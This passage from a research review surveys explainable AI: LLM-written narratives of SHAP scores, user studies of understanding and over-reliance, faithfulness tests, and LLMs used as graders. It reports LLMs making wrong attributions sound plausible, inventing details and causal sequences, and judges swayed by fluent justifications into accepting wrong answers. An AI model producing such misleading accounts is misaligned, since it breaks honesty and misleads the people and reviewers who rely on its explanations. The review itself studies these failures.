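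Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried to detect unreasonable suggestions with perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a language model. "Exercise is unhealthy", for example, had almost three times the perplexity of "Exercise is healthy". When they made 47 suggestions less reasonable by hand, perplexity rose for all but five. But when LLMs wrote suggestions to justify the reversed SHAP scores, perplexity fell for two of the four models. The LLMs had apparently made wrong claims sound plausible, which is when readers most need a warning.

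Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, argue that explanations should tell a connected story instead of listing scores. Their example is a 22-year-old applicant who asks for €3,632 and whom the model classes as a good credit risk. The SHAP scores are +0.13 for the credit amount and −0.12 for age, where positive scores push towards bad credit risk. A plain list of these scores does not explain the sign convention, so a reader could think the amount helped the applicant. The narrative makes the direction clear by describing how the model "starts by looking at" the credit amount, and how the applicant's age then pulls the assessment back towards good credit risk.

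This story is easier to follow, but its sequence is invented. Shapley values average over all orders of adding the features, so they don't show which feature the model used first. The story could still pass every check of rank, sign and value, even though nobody observed the process it describes.

Cedro and Martens propose seven measures of how much a text resembles a narrative. One of them is

(perplexity with sentences shuffled − perplexity in the original order) / perplexity in the original order

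Shuffling a connected story should make it less predictable, while shuffling a list of separate facts should make little difference. The measure distinguishes stories from lists, but it doesn't detect whether a story is true, so an invented sequence of steps could raise the score.

### What readers prefer and what they understand

The early user studies mostly asked people for their opinions. Zytek, Pidò and Veeramachaneni (2024), in *LLMs for XAI*, showed 20 people both narratives and bar graphs based on the same SHAP scores. Twelve preferred the narratives, four preferred the graphs and the rest had no preference. On a five-point scale, the narratives scored 4.55 for clarity and the graphs 3.57. The researchers had selected the best-rated narratives from an earlier experiment, so typical LLM output might score lower.

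In a larger survey by Martens and colleagues, 66 people without data science training judged SHAPstories convincing in 93.2% of cases. The participants answered a yes-or-no question and did not see the SHAP graph, so the result does not show that they preferred the narratives to SHAP, although the paper describes them as finding the narratives "more convincing".

A convincing narrative can also be wrong. In the paper's example of a SHAPstory about a loan, the applicant lives in "their own house", but the table lists the home as rented.

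The data scientists, who also saw the SHAP graphs, were less enthusiastic about using the narratives for themselves. Only 38.9% thought the narratives made them more confident in their own understanding, but 83.3% said they would be likely to use them to explain predictions to a general audience.

Martens and colleagues then tested understanding directly, with 68 people who took the role of a bank employee. Each person answered four questions using SHAPstories and four using SHAP graphs:

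| Question | Correct with narrative | Correct with graph |
|---|---|---|
| Which summary best explains the assessment? | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| How would changing two features affect the decision? | 64.7% | 48.5% |
| Which statement matches the explanation? | 67.6% | 61.7% |
| Would you approve the loan? (agreement with the model) | 44.1% | 44.1% |

The differences on the first two questions were statistically significant. These results are much better evidence than a rating of clarity, but the first question may favour narratives because GPT-4 had been prompted to end each one with a summary. The second question is about feature values that the applicant does not have, which a SHAP table does not cover. The last question measures agreement with the model, which could be wrong, rather than the quality of the decision.

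Truss and colleagues measured how well people thought they understood a model. They showed 128 participants seven explanation graphics, including SHAP, LIME and saliency maps, with and without text written by GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model. The text raised agreement with "I understand how the model works" from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and trust in the prediction from 3.76 to 4.01. People who seldom used XAI tools gained the most. Statistically, higher perceived understanding accounted for nearly all of the increase in trust. The study did not test whether people's understanding was correct or whether the predictions deserved more trust.

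The text also included information that was not in the graphics, because the prompt told the LLM to include any relevant improvements in accuracy from the original studies. For a heatmap of a faulty circuit board, the LLM added that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. A reader could reasonably trust the system more after learning this, without understanding the heatmap any better. The circuit board example also produced the largest gain in perceived understanding, but the study cannot show whether the accuracy figures contributed.

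### Decisions and over-reliance

An explanation improves decisions if it helps people accept correct predictions and reject wrong ones. If it makes them accept wrong predictions more often, they are relying on the model too much. Trust ratings cannot distinguish between these effects.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people each made 20 decisions about either people's incomes or whether students would pass a class. They saw GPT-4o's prediction alone or with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. GPT-4o wrote the reasons for its own predictions without SHAP, so it was an explainer rather than a translator, but the study still provides evidence on how written reasons affect decisions.

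The explanations did not significantly change the accuracy of people's decisions. People followed GPT-4o more often when they received the neutral explanation than when they saw only the prediction. In an unplanned analysis, much of this increase came from cases where GPT-4o was wrong, which would explain why relying more on a fairly accurate model did not make people more accurate. Participants learned after each decision whether they were right, but this feedback apparently did not keep them from following GPT-4o more often when it was wrong.

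More persuasive explanations did not increase reliance further. People followed GPT-4o's advice somewhat less often with the extremely persuasive explanations than with the neutral ones, and they took longer to decide. More forceful text therefore seems to have little benefit, even for a company that only wants people to follow its model's advice.

These results are compatible with the better comprehension scores in the loan study, because someone may correctly understand that low savings counted against an applicant and still not know whether the model's prediction is right. The two studies also used different kinds of explanation, so the reliance results may not apply fully to narratives based on SHAP. A direct test would show people correct and incorrect predictions with SHAP graphs, checked narratives or no explanation, and measure how often they accepted each kind of prediction.

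### Translate or challenge?

Suh, Alperin and colleagues warned that smoother prose can increase reliance without improving understanding. They propose that LLMs challenge explanations as well as translate them. In the student example, the LLM could add that going out less might not improve the result, because a SHAP score describes the model's prediction, not the causes of exam success. The increase in reliance on wrong predictions supports their concern, but none of these user studies tested whether narratives that challenge the explanation would prevent it.

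Plain translation's main advantage is that software can check it. A statement about a feature's rank, sign or value either matches the SHAP table or doesn't. An LLM's objection to a score usually goes beyond the table, so the check cannot confirm it, just as it cannot confirm the invented reasons in other narratives. The LLM might also object because the score conflicts with its general knowledge, which is the same reason it reversed implausible signs. A user could then dismiss scores that accurately describe a badly trained model.

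A narrative can avoid some of this conflict by reporting a surprising score correctly and pointing out that it is surprising. In an example from He and Martens, a patient's age slightly raised the risk predicted by a diabetes model, even though the patient was 29, younger than average. The LLM that advised on style suggested adding the word "paradoxically". The sentence would still match the SHAP table, and the added word would give a doctor a reason to run the model again with a different age.

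## How do researchers choose a method and check its explanations?

Many people choose an explanation method because it is convenient, and many of them do not know how to check its explanations. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed researchers and practitioners about a recent project involving explainable AI. Nine of the 43 respondents had used only models simple enough to read directly, so the main results cover the other 34.

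### Reasons for choosing a method

Feature attribution was the most common kind of method. Of the 34 respondents, 24 (70.6%) reported using it, but they named 16 different techniques. Only eight respondents had used explanations based on LLMs, and four had used mechanistic interpretability.

Respondents could give more than one reason for choosing a method. The most common was ease of implementation or good documentation (52.9%), followed by popularity (47.1%), rigorous research backing (29.4%) and a user-friendly interface (23.5%). None of these four reasons concerns whether the method suited the question, so the low figure for research backing does not prove that people chose carelessly. The results fit Calderon and Reichart's suggestion that convenient software explains much of the use of LIME and SHAP outside language research.

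The survey also asked how people had checked that their explanations were correct:

| Check | Share of the 34 respondents |
|---|---|
| Comparison with expert knowledge | 44.1% |
| Sanity checks suited to the subject | 38.2% |
| A clear quantitative measure | 35.3% |
| No check, but the explanations matched expectations | 14.7% |
| User study | 11.8% |
| No check, and unsure whether the explanations were correct | 8.8% |

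The most common check mainly measures plausibility, which is whether an explanation looks right to people. For example, an expert would have rejected LIME's high score for "Posting" in the newsgroup classifier, although that score correctly showed what the classifier had learned.

When asked about difficulties, 44.1% of respondents said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, but 76.5% said their method had helped significantly or moderately. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite earlier research in which data scientists were enthusiastic about explanation tools they misunderstood, so these reports of success are weak evidence that the explanations were right.

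The survey had only 34 respondents. Even if they had been a random sample, the 44.1% would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points, and the gap between convenience and popularity is two people. The respondents also chose to take part, and people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to do so. About 71% worked at universities and 18% in industry. Their projects involved all kinds of models, so the survey cannot show how people choose methods for LLMs in particular.

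### What research papers report

Among the 617 conference papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues classified by topic, 77% proposed a new method, 56% claimed to test faithfulness and 11% claimed to have run a user study. Only 11% formally defined explainability or interpretability. Gemini recorded what each paper claimed, so a weak faithfulness test counted the same as a strong one. User studies were more common at ACL 2025, the language conference, where about 20% of the explanation papers had one.

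Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) found a much lower rate in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They collected 18,254 papers with keywords about explainability and found 253 that used terms suggesting an evaluation with people. Of these, 128 included a human study, which is 0.7% of the total. But 11% of the 617 conference papers is more than 60, about half as many as Suh, Smith and colleagues found in a collection 30 times larger. The 2025 search terms may have missed studies described in other words, and Gemini may have accepted some doubtful claims. By either count, most papers on explanation do not test it on people.

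### What each check can establish

A faithfulness test compares an explanation with the model's behaviour. Suppose a classifier calls a film review negative if it contains either "dull" or "boring", and a review contains both. An explanation that highlights only "dull" fails a test that deletes the highlighted word, because the label stays negative. It passes a test that keeps only the highlighted word, because "dull" is enough for a negative label. The first test checks whether the word was necessary, and the second whether it was sufficient.

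Moshkovitz and colleagues say this kind of mismatch is why methods pass some faithfulness tests and fail others. Tests of saliency maps may alter the input, randomise the model, or retrain it without the highlighted features. These tests measure different things, so passing one does not show that a method is faithful in general.

One simple sanity check for an explanation method is to replace a trained network's weights with random numbers and run the method again. The random network has learned nothing, so if its explanation is similar to the original, the method may not reflect what the trained network learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from an experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it did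 not correct for the number of comparisons.

The paper cites results in which attribution, probing, sparse autoencoders and causal methods also produced plausible explanations of random networks. In its own demonstration, a probe predicted the sentiment of 300 sentences from film reviews using the activations of a randomised BERT. The probe may have been right about the activations, since even a random network passes on some information about the words it receives, but its success does not show that the network had learned to recognise sentiment. The paper recommends comparing every finding with the result for a random network, but considers this only a minimum requirement.

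A method can pass the sanity check and still rank the words wrongly. Conversely, a program that highlights emotional words in every review, without using the model, would fail the check because its output stays the same when the model changes. It could still do well when researchers delete the highlighted words, because a good sentiment classifier relies on many of the same ones.

A user study can show whether people do something better with an explanation than without it. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviews 97 papers with such studies and sorts their measures into trust, understanding, usability and the joint performance of people and AI. Explanations generally made people feel they understood a model better, but had mixed effects when their understanding was tested. A study that only collects opinions can therefore give a more favourable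 result than one that sets a task.

User studies do not test faithfulness, so a faithful explanation can fail one. Moshkovitz and colleagues describe a saliency map that correctly highlights a lesion in a mammogram but adds nothing to the diagnosis if the radiologist has already found the lesion. Similarly, it could be true that a lender's model would have approved a younger applicant, but this counterfactual gives the applicant nothing to act on.

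### Testing the faithfulness tests

Researchers usually do not know a model's real reasons, so they cannot easily tell whether a faithfulness test works. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, got around this by changing what a model believes. They might edit one copy to treat Berlin as the capital of France and another to treat London as the capital. Both copies should deny that Paris is the capital, but for different reasons. "Berlin is the capital of France" is then a faithful explanation for the first copy and an unfaithful one for the second. The score for a test is

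D = share of pairs in which the faithful explanation gets the higher score

and a test that assigned scores at random would get about 0.5.

Zaman and Srivastava applied seven tests to two models with seven and nine billion parameters. The tests included CC-SHAP, simulatability and the ways of altering a chain of thought described earlier. All seven often failed to beat the random baseline. Tests that gave a graded score did better than pass-or-fail tests. In the main experiments, the researchers inserted the false fact through the prompt and wrote the explanations themselves, so the tests might perform differently on the reasons a model gives for its ordinary answers.

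Different tests also give conflicting results for the same explanation. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) compared two tests on explanations for common-sense questions from the ECQA dataset. On average across four models, the tests gave different results for 48.3% of the explanations, close to the 50% expected from two unrelated tests that each pass half of the explanations.

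### Language models as graders

User studies are slow and expensive, so researchers may want to ask an LLM to judge explanations instead. *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 38 people with 38 runs each of GPT-4o and a small Mistral model. The people and models decided which of two species an iris belonged to, given LIME scores, similar flowers from the training data or no explanation. They then rated five statements about whether the explanation was understandable, satisfying, complete, useful and trustworthy.

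Like the people, both LLMs gave lower ratings when there was no explanation. The researchers found the LLMs' ratings comparable to people's only on whether the two real explanations were understandable, and concluded that LLMs were not ready to replace human judges. Their detailed results are more favorable to GPT-4o, whose ratings of LIME did not differ significantly from people's on any of the five statements, but a test with 38 people can miss real differences. GPT-4o's answers also varied far less than people's, so 38 runs of one model are a poor substitute for 38 independent opinions.

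GPT-4o classified the flowers about equally well with and without explanations, while people did worse without them. The prompt included the average measurements for each species, which may have been all it needed. An LLM that can do the task without explanations is a poor test of whether they help.

Other researchers have repeated existing user studies with LLMs in place of the participants. Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, reproduced most conclusions of one user study this way. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, adapted five user studies for 14 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and compared the models' rankings with the human results:

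| Task | Average rank correlation with the human result |
|---|---|
| Rating how likely one is to watch a recommended film | 0.76 |
| Learning a rule from explained examples | 0.71 |
| Deciding when to rely on a model's advice | 0.67 |
| Improving a model by changing its training data | 0.57 |
| Rating willingness to follow advice after a loan refusal | 0.51 |

The overall average was 0.65, and models ranged from 0.31 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.88 for GPT-5 mini. These figures are less precise than they look because the second, third and fourth tasks compared only three conditions, and half of all possible orders of three items correlate positively with the correct one. More capable models did not always score higher. Claude Opus 4.8 matched the human order exactly on two tasks but scored −0.5 on the task of improving a model. Kenny and colleagues recommend using LLMs to narrow down a list of candidate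 explanations before a study with people, not to replace the study.

Agreement tends to be weaker when LLMs grade individual explanations. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026), none of the three LLM judges' ratings correlated significantly with a user study. Two judges agreed closely about which explanations were trustworthy, but the third judge's ratings were unrelated to theirs. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) found at best fair agreement between LLMs and a legal expert on 30 documents from human rights cases, which were too few for a reliable estimate.

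Human ratings are not always a stable standard for comparison. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) had 216 people and 14 LLMs rate explanations of film recommendations. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement among the people was between 0.04 and 0.11. Average ratings from people and LLMs were similar for four of the five kinds of explanation, but no grader could match the individual ratings because people disagreed so much with each other.

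### Rewarding fluent text

Wardatzky and colleagues also found that people and LLMs both gave higher ratings to longer explanations and to ones that were harder to read. People gave their highest ratings to explanations by an LLM that had no information about the user's tastes or how the system had chosen the film, so it had to invent the connection between user and film. The LLM graders ranked these explanations second. Wardatzky and colleagues conclude that neither people nor LLMs reliably notice false content, and advise checking the facts separately.

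Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, measured how much a plausible explanation affects a grader. They asked 14 models to judge answers to questions about images, and kept the answer the same while adding different explanations:

| Text shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 42.4% | 23.3% |
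| Answer with a plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Answer with a chain of thought | 28.6% | 11.7% |

The explanations made the judges more willing to accept any answer, without clearly improving their ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points because the judges also accepted more correct answers. Someone who tracked only accuracy would therefore have missed most of the effect. Text written to be persuasive had no more influence than a plain justification. Generic text that didn't specifically support the answer did not make the judges more accepting, which suggests they responded to the content of an explanation and not just its presence.

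The effect was not universal. When answers came with explanations, Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 2 to 6 percentage points more of the wrong ones, and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected 6 to 11 points more. The judges were grading answers, not explanations, so the study is only indirect evidence about LLMs that grade faithfulness. It still gives reason to worry about them, because a grader that accepts a wrong answer due to a coherent justification is unlikely to detect that the justification is unfaithful.

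*C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) tested graders of reasoning more directly by replacing one step in each of 450 correct solutions to mathematics problems with a plausible but illogical one. When three LLMs read the whole solution, they reported an error in 88% to 94% of cases but identified the altered step in only 56% to 68%. They also reported errors in 40% to 55% of the original, correct solutions. In another test, the researchers removed 70% of the middle steps, and the LLMs still gave an average of about 3 out of 4 for completeness. These tests concern whether the written steps are sound and complete, and a grader that reads only the text has even less evidence for judging whether the steps reflect the model's actual computation.

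*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* avoids part of this problem by using an LLM to predict a model's answers instead of grading the model's explanations. A fluent but misleading explanation therefore lowers the score.

### Foundations before new methods?

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that the field has wrongly produced methods before agreeing on what they are for. They want researchers to define what an explanation should achieve and for whom, make claims that an experiment could disprove, and test explanations in the setting where people will use them. They consider counterfactuals a good example to follow, because finding the smallest change that alters a prediction is a clear objective that others can test.

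They want to keep automatic measures but validate them against a particular task. For example, a bank that uses explanations to find faults in its credit models could test whether explanations with higher stability scores help its staff find more faults. If so, the bank could use the stability score to compare new methods without repeating the study each time. Otherwise, a high score would not be a reason to choose a method for that job.

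Moshkovitz and colleagues answer three objections. One is that many existing methods are so flawed that building theory around them would waste time. They reply that work on foundations means setting goals and standards for future methods, not proving theorems about current ones. Another is that new methods give practitioners useful results sooner. Most respondents to the survey said their method had helped, which gives this objection some support, but Moshkovitz and colleagues think that neglecting foundations sacrifices larger gains later.

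The last objection is that theory often follows practice, as it did in deep learning. They reply that deep learning researchers could see progress because predictions became measurably more accurate, whereas explanation research has no comparable signal. The results on faithfulness tests support this, since researchers cannot measure progress with tests that often do no better than chance. But they may be too pessimistic about explanations meant to help people anticipate a model's behaviour, because researchers can measure how much those explanations improve people's predictions.
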